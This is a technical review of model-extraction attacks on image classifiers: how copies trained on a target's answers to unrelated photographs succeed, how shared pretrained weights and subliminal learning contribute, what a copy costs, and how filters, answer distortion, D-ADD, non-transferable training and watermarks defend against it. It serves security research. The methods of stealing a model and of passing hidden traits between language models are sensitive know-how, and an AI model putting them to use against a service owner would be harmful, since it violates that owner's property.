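In the 2018 Copycat study, Correia-Silva and colleagues started every copy from the same pretrained network as its target. They used a face-recognition network for expressions and an ImageNet network for objects and crosswalks. Target and copy therefore had the same initial weights in every layer except the last.

Starting from the same pretrained weights as the target could have helped the copies in two ways. A network pretrained to recognise faces already has filters that respond to eyes and mouths, so when it is trained on photographs of buses, it only has to learn how the target combines these features. The shared starting point can also mean that training the copy on almost any images moves its weights partly in the direction that the target's weights moved when it learned its task.

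If copying depends only on having useful features, any good pretrained network will do. But if the copy and the target need to share starting weights, copying works best when the copier happens to start from the same public network as the target's owner, and the 2018 results are weaker evidence about unrelated images in general.

Pretraining alone can't have produced those results, because the copy's last layer started with random weights and the copy could only guess before it was trained on the target's answers. Pretraining is also a poor explanation for why the non-domain copies beat the networks trained on small sets of labelled domain images, since those networks had the same pretraining.

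But pretraining affected how unfamiliar the query images were to the targets. The object and crosswalk targets had learned their first filters from ImageNet, which also supplied most of the queries. A photograph of a teapot was outside the crosswalk target's problem domain, but the target's filters had been trained on similar photographs. The expression target lacked this pretraining, and its copy had the lowest relative accuracy of the three, although the tasks differ in many other ways.

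### Targets trained from random weights

Atli and colleagues compared pretrained ResNet-34 targets with small targets trained from random weights. All the copies started from ImageNet weights and learned from soft labels on 100,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Task | Target | Target's accuracy | ResNet-34 copy | VGG-16 copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | ResNet-34, pretrained | 98.1% | 94.8% | 90.1% |
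| Traffic signs | 5 layers, random start | 91.5% | 54.5% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34, pretrained | 94.6% | 88.2% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 layers, random start | 84.5% | 61.4% | 64.7% |

The ResNet-34 copies kept 97% and 93% of the pretrained targets' accuracy, but only about 60% and 73% of the small targets' accuracy. The small targets made far too few mistakes to explain the lower percentages. The small traffic-sign target misclassified 8.5% of the test images, while its copy misclassified 45.5%.

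The starting weights may not be the cause either, because the small targets also differed from the pretrained ones in other ways. They had fewer layers, a different design and a different optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates). They also seem to have used images 32 pixels wide, whereas the pretrained targets used enlarged ones. The later version of the paper updated only some of its comparisons, so the copies of the small targets may have had poorer training settings.

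The VGG-16 copies help separate the effect of useful features from the effect of shared starting weights. A VGG-16 copy can't start from the same weights as a ResNet-34 target because their architectures differ, even though both were pretrained on ImageNet. The VGG-16 copy of the pretrained traffic-sign target still reached 90.1%, so a copy with good features can do well without starting from the same weights as the target.

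A match between copy and target may still improve the copy's accuracy. For the ResNet-34 targets, ResNet-34 copies were more accurate than VGG-16 copies by 4.7 points on traffic signs and 5.3 on CIFAR-10, but for the small targets they were less accurate by 1.7 and 3.3 points. If VGG-16 is otherwise the slightly better network for copying, as the small targets suggest, the match added about 6 points for traffic signs and 9 for CIFAR-10. This estimate is loose because it combines the effects of matching weights and matching designs, and batch size alone can make a bigger difference.

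### Copies trained from random weights

Oliynyk and colleagues also varied the copy's starting weights. They copied three CIFAR-10 targets using hard labels and either real CIFAR-10 images or artificial pictures of the same kinds of object. Some copies were SimpleNets, which are fairly small networks, with random starting weights, and others were ResNet-18s that started from ImageNet weights. The table gives fidelity after 45,000 queries.

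| Target | SimpleNet copy, real images | SimpleNet copy, artificial images | ResNet-18 copy, real images | ResNet-18 copy, artificial images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet, random start | 90.6% | 68.4% | 91.7% | 78.8% |
| ResNet-34, random start | 91.4% | 68.3% | 93.4% | 77.3% |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | 90.3% | 51.0% | 95.4% | 74.0% |

With artificial images, the SimpleNet copy agreed on 68% of test images with the two targets trained from scratch, but on only 51% with the pretrained target. With 1,000 queries, agreement was between 23% and 25% for all three targets, and the gap appeared as the number of queries grew. With real images, there was hardly any gap.

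Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that a copier should train the copy the way the owner trained the target. A likely reason is that the pretrained target relied on ImageNet features that a new network could not learn from 45,000 rather uniform pictures. Shared weights can't be the reason, because a SimpleNet and a ResNet-34 have none in common, and the copy matched both from-scratch targets equally well.

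Starting the copy from ImageNet weights saved many queries. With only 1,000 artificial images, the ResNet-18 copies reached 66% to 67% fidelity, almost as high as the SimpleNet copy's best result with 45,000. Part of that advantage may come from the different design, and part from the overlap between ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Copies in an earlier study also did much worse without pretrained weights, but Oliynyk and colleagues object that the study's pretraining images overlapped with the target's training images.

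### Where the two studies conflict

Atli and colleagues found that targets trained from scratch were harder to copy, but Oliynyk and colleagues found that training from scratch does not protect a target. Their pretrained ResNet-18 copy of the SimpleNet target, which was trained from scratch, classified 95.3% of test images correctly when it learned from real CIFAR-10 images. When it learned from artificial images, it was more accurate than the copy of the pretrained target.

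The studies differ in the labels, the number of queries and the quality of the targets. SimpleNet scored 91.8% on CIFAR-10, while the nine-layer target that Atli's group used scored 84.5%. But the difference in query images seems the most important. Oliynyk's group sent pictures of things the target had learned to classify, while Atli's group sent photographs of everything in ImageNet. A small network trained only on traffic signs has filters for signs, and its training doesn't make it use them consistently on a photograph of a kitchen. A pretrained target has filters that developed on such photographs.

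Neither study tests this explanation, but researchers could test it by sending ImageNet photographs, without the shared classes, to the three targets that Oliynyk's group used. If the explanation is right, copying with unrelated photographs works partly because the target learned from similar photographs. That can't be the only reason, since Wallace's copy had no pretraining and still learned to classify digits, an easy task, by training on pictures of clothes.

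### What the theorem about common weights says

Shared starting weights became a serious candidate explanation with the discovery of subliminal learning, in which a student network picks up a trait of its teacher from outputs that seem unrelated to that trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) described it in *Subliminal Learning*, mostly for language models. They also proved a theorem, which Kitkana and Arora (2026) summarise in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*.

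The theorem assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights, or nearly the same, and that each takes a single small step of gradient descent. The teacher's step improves it at its own task. The student's step makes its outputs more like the teacher's on some set of inputs, which don't have to come from that task. Then the student's step can't point away from the teacher's, and it generally improves the student at the teacher's task too.

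The argument is short. Suppose the teacher's step changes its weights by Δ_T. For a small step, its output on an input x then changes by JΔ_T, where J lists how fast the output changes with each weight. The student still has the original weights, so the difference between the two outputs is exactly this change. If the student reduces the squared difference by gradient descent, its weights change by

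$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta_T$$

where η is a positive number that sets the size of the step. The overlap between the two steps is

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

because a square is never negative. The teacher's step went in the direction that reduced its error fastest, so any sufficiently small step with a positive overlap reduces that error as well.

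For example, suppose a network has two weights and the teacher's step is (0.1, 0.2). On some unrelated input, the output rises by 3 per unit of the first weight and falls by 1 per unit of the second, so the teacher's output rises by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. With η = 0.1, the student moves by 0.1 × 0.1 × (3, −1) = (0.03, −0.01). Its second weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the overlap between the two steps is still positive, at 0.1 × 0.03 − 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.001.

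Now suppose the student started from other weights, so that its output on this input was 0.5 higher than the teacher's before the teacher learned anything. After the teacher has learned, the student's output is 0.4 too high. The student moves by (−0.12, 0.04), and the overlap is −0.004. The difference it is correcting comes mostly from the different starting weights rather than from what the teacher learned.

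The guarantee is weak even when the copy and the target start from the same weights. The overlap can be zero if the network's output for an input doesn't depend on any of the weights that the teacher changed, much as a copier can't detect a ReLU unit that none of its queries activate. The theorem also covers only one training step, and real training takes thousands.

### Learning digits from noise

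Cloud and colleagues also tested the idea on a digit classifier with three extra outputs that have no meaning. They trained the teacher on handwritten digits using only its ten class outputs. A student with the same starting weights then learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of noise. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the student's class outputs identified more than half of the test digits correctly, even though it never trained on a digit, a label or a class output.

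Kitkana and Arora repeated this 100 times, using a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 units and 60,000 noise images. Accuracy averaged 55.3% but ranged from 26.3% to 76.0%, so it depends a lot on chance.

They also checked whether the one-step argument holds over a whole training run. At each step they compared the student's actual update with the one that would have improved it most on real digits. The two overlapped positively on 78% of steps, but only slightly. Their average cosine was 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. When the group removed the overlapping part from every update, accuracy fell to 10.1%, about the level of guessing, although the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. The fall is unsurprising, because the group had removed the part of each update that helps with digits, but it confirms that many tiny overlaps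 add up to the whole effect and that the student can match the teacher's outputs without them.

In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) used a smaller network with one hidden layer of 100 units and 20 extra outputs. Their teacher scored 96.4%.

| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.2% |
| Different starting weights | 9.5% |
| Same start, only the hidden layer learns | 73.1% |
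| Same start, only the extra outputs' weights learn | 8.4% |
| Same start, no training | 8.4% |

The third row shows that nearly all the useful learning happens in the hidden layer, which the class outputs and the extra outputs share. The fourth and fifth rows had to be equal because the weights of the extra outputs don't affect the class outputs. In another control, Blank and colleagues let only the biases change (the constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums). Accuracy stayed near 10%, so training has to change the weights that connect the student's layers.

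Li and colleagues also worked out what happens to the class scores. In the one-step case, the scores for a given digit change by

$$\Delta z \approx \eta\,\eta_T\, M M^\top (-\nabla \ell)$$

Here −∇ℓ is the change in scores that would most reduce the teacher's error on that digit, and η and η_T are the two networks' step sizes. M measures how strongly the hidden layer links the extra outputs on a noise image to the class outputs on the digit. A matrix of the form MMᵀ can shrink a vector or turn it but can't reverse it, so the scores never move against the correction.

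For longer training, they split the change in scores into a part of this helpful form and two others, which arise because the network's gradients drift and because the teacher also learned from other digits. They assume, without proof, that those two parts are noise that averages out. This assumption fits the small and mostly positive overlaps that Kitkana and Arora measured.

The formula also explains why the number of extra outputs matters. With one extra output, M has a single column and can pass on only one direction of change. In the experiments, accuracy rose steeply between one and ten extra outputs and then levelled off. Noise also worked better than real digits as input, while a single constant image worked badly. Li's group attributes this to noise exciting more directions in the hidden layer. However, noise failed as a query set for the much deeper Copycat targets.

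### Why a different start is less of a problem for a copier

A copier depends much less on a common start than the student that got 9.5% with different starting weights, because the copier trains the class outputs directly on the target's answers. The student never trains its class outputs, so the weights that turn hidden activations into class scores keep their starting values. Those weights can work only if each hidden unit has the same role in both networks. With separate random starts, unit 17 may respond to loops in the teacher and to straight strokes in the student, and the untrained class weights then combine the wrong units. A copy can learn the right class weights whatever order its hidden units are in.

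The language-model experiments are a better guide in one respect, because their students train on outputs that they also use when tested. Typically, researchers give the teacher a preference for some animal and have it produce sequences of numbers, then train the student on those numbers and ask the student to name its favourite animal. In one such test by Blank and colleagues, a student that started from the same model as the teacher named cats 67.7% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training. For students from four other sizes of the same model family, the rate changed by less than four percentage points, and none clearly gained the preference.

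Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, looked for weaker effects using thousands of training runs. They used two families of language models, Pythia and OLMo, whose members differ in initial weights or pretraining data. The table gives the share of students whose preference for the animal exceeded that of every control student, and the median gain among those students in percentage points.

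| What teacher and student share | Pythia, share of students | Pythia, median gain | OLMo, share of students | OLMo, median gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Pretraining data only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

(For Pythia, "pretraining data" means the order of the data, since all the models learned from the same collection. For OLMo it means the collection itself.)

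The copy and the target therefore don't need to start from the same weights, even for subliminal learning, but starting from the same pretrained model helps a great deal. In Pythia, the initial weights mattered more than the order of the data, while in OLMo, the shared collection of data seems to have mattered at least as much as the initial weights. The preference also passed between Pythia and OLMo models, which have different architectures.

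These figures come from students trained on the teacher's actual numbers, which are equivalent to hard labels. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities instead, students that started from the same model as the teacher had no consistent advantage. Copycat used hard labels, and its targets and copies started from the same pretrained network, so it most resembles the first row of the table. If that comparison holds, sharing initial weights could have helped the Copycat copies noticeably. But learning an animal preference in a language model is very different from copying an expression classifier, and the digit experiments used small fully connected networks, not deep convolutional ones.

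### Measuring the effect in Copycat

Copying can work without shared starting weights, because the AlexNet copies in the 2021 Copycat paper could not share any with their VGG-16 targets. Those copies were less accurate, but AlexNet is also a weaker network, so their lower accuracy does not show how much shared starting weights contribute. No published study appears to have measured this for Copycat.

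The experiment would not be difficult. A researcher could pretrain VGG-16 twice on ImageNet from different random weights to get two networks, A and B, with equally good features but different weights. The researcher would then train an expression target from each network, send both targets the same photographs, and train copies of each target from three starting points.

| Copy starts from | Target started from A | Target started from B |
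|---|---|---|
| Network A | Common start and good features | Good features only |
| Network B | Good features only | Common start and good features |
| Random weights | Neither | Neither |

The average difference between the cells with a common start and those with good features only would measure the effect of common weights. A and B appear equally often in both groups, so it would not matter if one were slightly better. The difference between the cells with good features only and those with neither would measure the effect of pretraining the copy. A third target, trained from random weights, would show whether the target's own pretraining matters, as the results of Atli's group suggest it does.

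Each target would need to label the photographs only once, because all its copies can use the same labels. The experiment needs repeats because relative accuracy in the three Copycat runs on expressions had a standard deviation of 1.3 points. With ten copies in each cell, the comparison for common weights would have a standard error of about 0.4 points, small enough to detect an effect of one or two points. The experiment should measure fidelity as well as accuracy, because common weights might mainly help the copy reproduce the target's mistakes.

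Under reading (c), the target's labels on non-domain images are enough without help from related pretraining. ImageNet contains many photographs of people, so a test of this reading would also have to exclude them from the copies' pretraining images. If copies that started from different weights from the target's and were pretrained without any faces still came close to the target, the case for unrelated images would be much stronger.

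## What does this mean for the security of a deployed classifier?

Keeping a classifier's training images secret, hiding its weights and returning only the winning class (a hard label) do not by themselves prevent copying. A copier who has no images from the domain can send unrelated photographs, and Correia-Silva and colleagues needed only hard labels for all seven tasks in their 2021 paper. Generated images can also work. *D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that uses them with hard labels, and the resulting copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier scored 89.0%, compared with 94.3% for the target.

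Returning only hard labels still helps, especially when a task has many similar classes, such as species of bird. But it also makes the service less useful to honest customers. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Khaled, Dhaouadi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that acts on a prediction only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. The car couldn't make that check if it received only a class name.

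A copy can harm the original classifier's owner in two ways. A competitor can offer it in place of the original, which only requires the copy to be accurate. An attacker can also use the copy's weights to look for images that the original will misclassify, since adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. This attack depends on the copy sharing the original's weaknesses, which relative accuracy does not measure.

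In most copying experiments, researchers trained the target themselves in a laboratory. Two of the copies described earlier were of commercial services, Microsoft's emotion-recognition service and the face-description service that researchers copied with the Knockoff method for about $30. Both show that a stranger can copy a live service, but researchers made them to test a method, so they are not evidence of how often anyone does so for profit. Zhao and colleagues cite a $35 million fraud in the United Arab Emirates as a real-world example of the danger, but that case involved a voice, not an image classifier.

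### What a copy costs

In 2018 Microsoft charged $0.10 per thousand answers, so Correia-Silva and colleagues paid $342.07 for the 3,420,662 answers in their query set. Collecting them took just under four days. They trained their networks on a desktop computer with a single consumer graphics card, so the computing was also cheap.

Copying this service with unrelated photographs cost 52 times as much as copying it with faces. The group sent the service the 65,660 faces in their small domain set, which took less than two hours and cost $6.57. The resulting copy scored 35.4% on the test faces, compared with 34.1% for the copy made with unrelated photographs.

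By the time of the 2021 paper, the price had risen to $1.00 per thousand for the first million answers. With a million answers, the copy reached 90.3% of the service's accuracy, so the group put the cost of a realistic attack at $1,000 or more. They compared this with the cost of having people label a target's training images, using the prices of a Google labelling service. On this view, copying pays as long as the answers cost less than the labels. The price at which the two are equal is

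$$\text{price per 1,000 answers} = \frac{\text{cost of labelling the training images}}{\text{number of queries} \,/\, 1{,}000}$$

Labelling the training images of the group's own expression classifier would have cost $1,900. If a copier needs a million answers, the service would have to charge $1.90 per thousand to make copying as expensive as labelling. Microsoft charged a little over half of that. The same calculation gives very different prices for the group's seven tasks:

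| Task | Cost of labelling | Queries for a copy | Price per 1,000 answers needed to deter copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human actions | $45,075 | 500,000 | $90.15 |
| Handwritten digits | $2,000 | 100,000 | $20.00 |
| Everyday objects | $1,575 | 100,000 | $15.75 |
| Traffic signs | $1,120 | 100,000 | $11.20 |
| Facial expressions | $1,900 | 500,000 | $3.80 |
| House numbers | $1,680 | 500,000 | $3.36 |
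| Pedestrians | $840 | 500,000 | $1.68 |

The classifiers that are easiest to copy need the highest prices, because the copier spreads the same saving over fewer queries. Honest customers would have to pay those prices too. (The prices for answers and labels date from 2021 or earlier, so an owner would have to repeat the calculation with current ones.)

The figure for human actions is probably much too high. It is based on labelling each of 1.8 million video frames separately, although frames from the same clip show the same action and could share one label. But the calculation leaves out the cost of collecting the images, paying experts and training the target, which a copier also avoids. For tasks like medical diagnosis, where images are hard to get and labelling takes a specialist, those costs could be far larger than anything in the table.

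Labelling every image the target learned from may also be unnecessary. At the group's rate of about 3.4 cents per image, labelling the 980 original photographs in the small face set would cost about $33, and those photographs were enough to train the network that scored 82.5% on the test faces. The $1,000 copy of Microsoft's service would have scored about 32% if the service still scored 35.1%. Copying makes economic sense when the target is good and domain images are scarce, but neither was true for this service and these test faces.

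Limiting how fast a customer can send queries gives some protection. The service answered both of the group's query sets at almost exactly ten images per second, which suggests that it had such a limit. At one per second, the four days of querying would have taken about 40. But where 100,000 queries are enough, sending them at that slower rate would still take only about 28 hours. Atli and colleagues conclude that rate limits and identity checks slow copying but don't prevent it, and make the service less useful to honest customers.

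Prices and rate limits on a server don't protect a classifier that its owner sells inside a product. Correia-Silva and colleagues mention a robot with built-in image recognition, whose buyer can query it as often as they like. The networks in such products are often compressed, with weights stored at lower precision to save memory and power. Khaled and colleagues found that compressed networks were as vulnerable to copying as the originals.

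### Refusing unfamiliar queries

Copying a classifier with unrelated photographs has a weakness: the photographs look nothing like what an honest customer would send. Someone using a traffic sign classifier has little reason to send it pictures of kitchens. The owner can therefore add a filter that refuses images from outside the classifier's domain, which provides the "none of these" option that softmax lacks.

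The detector that Atli and colleagues built to recognise ImageNet photographs can serve as such a filter. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet, kept its weights fixed and replaced only the last layer, which they trained to separate the target's own training images from 90,000 ImageNet photographs. An owner can train this layer in minutes without a graphics card. The group then tested the filter on new ImageNet photographs and on photographs from OpenImages, a collection not used in training. Test images from the target's own collection represented honest queries.

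| Target | ImageNet queries caught | OpenImages queries caught | Honest queries wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina disease | 99% | 99% | 1% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 99% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 96% | 4% |
| Birds | 93% | 93% | 7% |
| Objects (Caltech) | 63% | 61% | 41–44% |

The filter suits specialised classifiers. The group considers it unsuitable for a general service such as the Caltech classifier, whose 256 kinds of object are so varied that almost any photograph could be a legitimate query.

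Even the good results look worse when we account for how rare copiers are. Suppose one in a thousand queries to the bird classifier comes from a copier. Out of 100,000 queries, the filter would catch 93 of the copier's 100 but also flag about 7,000 of the 99,900 honest ones, so only about 1.3% of flagged queries would come from the copier. For the traffic-sign classifier, the share would be about 9%. An owner can refuse to answer flagged queries, but should not treat a single flagged query as evidence of theft.

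The bird filter catches 93% of the queries, but about 7,000 of 100,000 ImageNet photographs would still get through. These are probably the ones most like the target's birds, so the filter doesn't remove 93% of what a copy can learn. Atli's group did not train copies on the images that passed, so the remaining risk is unknown.

Detectors that rely on the target's own outputs need no examples of unfamiliar images, but they perform worse. The simplest flags any query on which the target's confidence is low. When Atli and colleagues set it to flag 5% of legitimate queries, it caught 39% of the ImageNet photographs sent to the bird target, 33% of those sent to the CIFAR-10 target and 5% of those sent to the retina target. A detector that measures distance in feature space caught 99% of the photographs sent to the retina target, but only 12% of those sent to the bird target.

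Filters that look for unfamiliar images don't catch queries that resemble ordinary use. Atli and colleagues accept this limit, and conclude that a service offering many cheap answers cannot rule out copying by someone with suitable images. Such a filter is still useful because it removes the advantage of unrelated photographs, so the copier needs images from the classifier's own domain again.

### Changing the answers

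An owner can also answer suspicious queries misleadingly. A copy learns from whatever labels it gets, so wrong ones can do more damage than missing ones. Adaptive Misinformation, which Kariyappa and Qureshi proposed in 2020, mixes the target's answer with that of a second network trained to be wrong:

$$y' = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\,m(x)$$

Here f is the target and m is the misleading network. The weight α is close to 0 when the target's highest probability is above a threshold and close to 1 when it is below. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the target gives a blurred photograph of a happy face the probabilities 0.45 for happiness, 0.35 for surprise and 0.20 for fear. The customer then gets the misleading network's answer, perhaps 0.80 for fear. The defence therefore harms honest customers whose images are hard to classify, and it misses unrelated photographs that the target classifies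 with high confidence.

Other defences change every answer a little, so they do not need to identify suspicious customers. Prediction poisoning (Orekondy and colleagues, 2020) uses another network as a stand-in for the copy. For each query, it calculates how different answers would change the stand-in's weights, then returns probabilities that push training in a harmful direction. Gradient redirection works similarly. Deception, the method proposed by Khaled and colleagues, distorts the probabilities with a fixed formula and needs no second network.

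The owner has to limit the distortion, or the service becomes useless. A common measure of distortion is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities. If the classifier's original probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and the service returns 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the changes of 0.27, 0.11 and 0.16 add up to 0.54. The winning class is the same, but a customer who acts only on predictions above 0.6 would ignore this one.

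Khaled and colleagues compared several defences, limiting the distortion to 0.9 and the increase in the target's error to 1%. The copier sent 50,000 images and received soft labels. The table gives the copy's accuracy, calculated from the error rates they report.

| Target's task | Query images | No defence | Adaptive Misinformation | Prediction poisoning | Gradient redirection | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
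| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 82.0% | 80.1% | 78.5% | 78.4% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 43.1% | 40.2% | 39.7% | 39.2% | 29.7% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 69.1% | 41.7% | 59.6% | 56.3% | 40.3% |
| Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | 92.8% | 88.0% | 85.2% | 88.9% | 78.3% |
| Birds | Everyday objects | 38.9% | 11.1% | 22.9% | 18.0% | 14.4% |

The defences protect some classifiers better than others. Copies of bird classifiers lost most of their accuracy, while copies of CIFAR-10 classifiers lost at most four points. Even when the target's error was allowed to rise by 5%, the best defence only reduced the CIFAR-10 copy's accuracy to about 73%.

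Small pictures of animals and vehicles were enough to copy, with 92.8% accuracy, an undefended traffic-sign classifier that had started from random weights. In the experiments by Atli's group, copies of a small traffic-sign classifier that had also started from random weights reached only about 55%. That low figure may therefore have had more to do with the small network, the size of the images or the training settings than with the random start.

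Some of the defences also slow the target down. An undefended target took about 0.1 milliseconds per answer. Prediction poisoning took 58 milliseconds with CIFAR-10's ten classes and 499 with CIFAR-100's hundred. Gradient redirection took 4 and 22 milliseconds respectively, and Deception took no more than 0.11.

Defences that distort the probabilities but leave the winning class unchanged cannot protect a service from copying that uses only the winning class, as Copycat did. To affect such a copy, the service has to return the wrong class for some queries, so it needs a reliable way to choose which ones.

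### Judging a customer's queries together

D-ADD, the defence by Mei and colleagues, bases that choice on a customer's recent queries as a group. One odd photograph may come from an honest customer with an unusual camera, but a long run of them is less likely to come from an honest customer.

For each class, the owner stores the average position of the training images in feature space and how they spread around it. The service then keeps the positions of each customer's last 16 or 32 queries and sorts them by the class the target gave them. For each class c, it compares the two groups:

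$$d_c = \lVert \mu_c^r - \mu_c^a \rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\Big[\Sigma_c^r + \Sigma_c^a - 2\big(\Sigma_c^r\Sigma_c^a\big)^{1/2}\Big]$$

Here μ is an average and Σ is a covariance matrix, which measures spread. The label r refers to the training images and a to the customer's account. The suspicion score is the average of these distances, weighted by the number of recent queries in each class. If the score exceeds a threshold, the customer gets a random label.

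With only one feature, the distance is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose the feature has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 for the training images of one class. An honest customer's recent queries might have an average of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 1.8, for a distance of 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. Unrelated photographs in the same class might have an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, for a distance of 4 + 2.25 = 6.25. A single query with the value 3 would be unremarkable, since it is only one standard deviation below the training average, but sixteen queries all close to 3 would be unusual.

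Mei and colleagues also shift each query's position towards the centres of the classes to which the target classifier assigns high probability. Images that clearly belong to one class move closer to its centre, while images that resemble no class hardly move. This helps distinguish an honest customer's slightly different images from unrelated ones.

The group then measured how many of a copier's queries would get through if the service accepted 95% of honest ones. When the copier queried a CIFAR-10 target with CIFAR-100 pictures, D-ADD let through 0.03% of the queries, while a detector based on the target's confidence let through 34%. In a harder test, the honest queries were STL-10 photographs of the same kinds of object as in CIFAR-10, and the shares rose to 5.7% for D-ADD and 58% for the confidence detector.

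The next table shows the accuracy of copies trained on soft labels. The ensemble defence, also by Kariyappa and colleagues, combines several networks whose predictions agree on domain images but differ on unfamiliar ones. This changes the target's decision regions outside the domain, so its predictions there reveal less about its predictions inside the domain.

| Target | Query images | No defence | Adaptive Misinformation | Ensemble | D-ADD |
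|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 97.2% | 83.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 48.7% | 27.5% | 15.3% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.1% | 77.2% | 68.5% | 12.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 49.3% | 51.0% | 41.2% | 3.2% |
| 17 kinds of flower | Indoor scenes | 82.4% | 27.2% | 30.2% | 6.9% |

With D-ADD, every copy was close to guessing. It worked about as well when the copier used generated images, with soft or hard labels. (The 51.0% for Adaptive Misinformation probably reflects differences between training runs, since the defence should not improve a copy.)

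The undefended copies are further evidence that a network can learn a task from unrelated images. About 15,600 photographs of rooms were enough to copy a flower classifier, and the copy reached 82.4% accuracy, compared with 88.8% for the target. Some of the rooms contain flowers, but hardly enough to teach a network to distinguish 17 kinds.

Honest customers lost little accuracy in these tests. The largest drop in the target's accuracy was from 74.53% to 74.16%, on CIFAR-100, although the paper's text gives the worst case as below 0.1%. But these figures apply only to customers whose images come from the same collection as the training images. The STL-10 test suggests that customers with different images would trigger the defence more often, and the group did not report how many correct answers those customers would lose.

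A random label is also worse for an honest customer than a refusal, because nothing warns them that it is wrong. Such an error may be acceptable when sorting holiday photographs, but not when diagnosing eye disease. D-ADD could presumably refuse to answer instead, which would give the copier less to learn from without misleading anyone.

In another experiment, the D-ADD defence restored the need for domain images. A copier with 500 CIFAR-10 images could use them alone to make a copy with 36.3% accuracy. Adding CIFAR-100 pictures raised the accuracy to 87.4% when the target was undefended, but lowered it to 11.0% when D-ADD was in place. With 5,000 domain images, the copy made from those alone reached 70.5%, so the defence protects much less against someone who already has a good supply.

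Mei and colleagues acknowledge that the defence works only if the service knows which queries come from the same customer. Honest customers' queries must also, on the whole, be more like the training images than a copier's are.

### Targets trained to mislead outside their domain

The owner can also build the protection into the target itself. Two classifiers can agree on every domain image and still give different answers elsewhere, as the one-dimensional example with f and g showed in reverse. Non-transferable learning makes use of this freedom. It trains the target to be accurate on domain images and uninformative on a chosen collection of outside images. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher*, give the training objective as

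$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{domain}} - \min\big(1,\ \alpha\cdot\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}\cdot\mathcal{L}_{\text{feat}}\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary penalty for mistakes on domain images. 𝓛_out measures how much the target's outputs differ between outside images and domain images, and 𝓛_feat measures how far apart the two kinds of image lie in feature space. Training lowers the total, so it pushes the two kinds apart. α sets how strong this push is, and the cap of 1 keeps it from outweighing the first term.

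A target trained this way tends to assign all the outside images to the same class, so a copier who sends them learns nothing about the boundaries between classes.

Hong and colleagues trained such targets on CIFAR-10, with either STL-10 photographs or pictures of digits as the outside images. They then trained copies on the targets' outputs.

| Images used for the copy | Outside images from STL-10 | Outside images of digits |
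|---|---|---|
| Target's accuracy | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Domain images only | 80.4% | 82.2% |
| Outside images only | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Both | 76.6% | 81.8% |

Copies trained only on outside images did no better than guessing. This was true even of copies trained on STL-10, whose photographs show the same kinds of object as CIFAR-10 and so belong to its domain by subject.

However, the copier in this test used the same outside collections that the target had been trained to mislead on. The owner of a real service would not know which photographs a copier will choose. A target trained to give uninformative answers to digits might still give useful ones to ImageNet photographs, which this experiment did not test. An owner could add a large general collection to the training, but would then need to check the protection on other collections, as Atli's group did for their filter.

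The protection was also uneven when the copier used generated images. With house numbers or CIFAR-10 as the domain, the targets' accuracy was between 90.8% and 94.4%, while their copies' ranged from 6.4% to 89.5%, depending on the task, the networks and the method of generating images. Hong and colleagues also show that a copier who has the target's weights can often recover much of the lost accuracy. A hosted classifier's weights are normally secret, but a copier may be able to get the weights of a network inside a product.

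Training a target to mislead could seriously harm its honest customers. The target that learned to mislead on STL-10 photographs classified only 10.4% of them correctly, although they show ordinary cars, dogs and ships. Mei and colleagues used photographs from the same collection to represent honest customers of a CIFAR-10 classifier, so the same photograph can count as an attack in one study and a legitimate query in the other. An owner has to decide which kinds of unfamiliar image to support before training a target like this, because it will fail on the rest even for paying customers.

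### Proving that a network is a copy

An owner who cannot prevent copying may still be able to prove it afterwards. Similar accuracy does not prove copying, since two networks can learn the same task independently. The controls in the Copycat thesis showed that similar heatmaps are not enough either. The owner needs to show that the suspect network has a property it would be unlikely to have unless it had learned from the target's answers.

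A watermark can help an owner detect a copied classifier. Atli and colleagues describe DAWN, a watermarking method by some of the same researchers. The service deliberately answers a small share of queries wrongly and records the images with their wrong answers. A copy trained on those answers learns some of the mistakes. If the copier later offers the copy to the public, the owner can send it the recorded images and count how many of the wrong answers it repeats.

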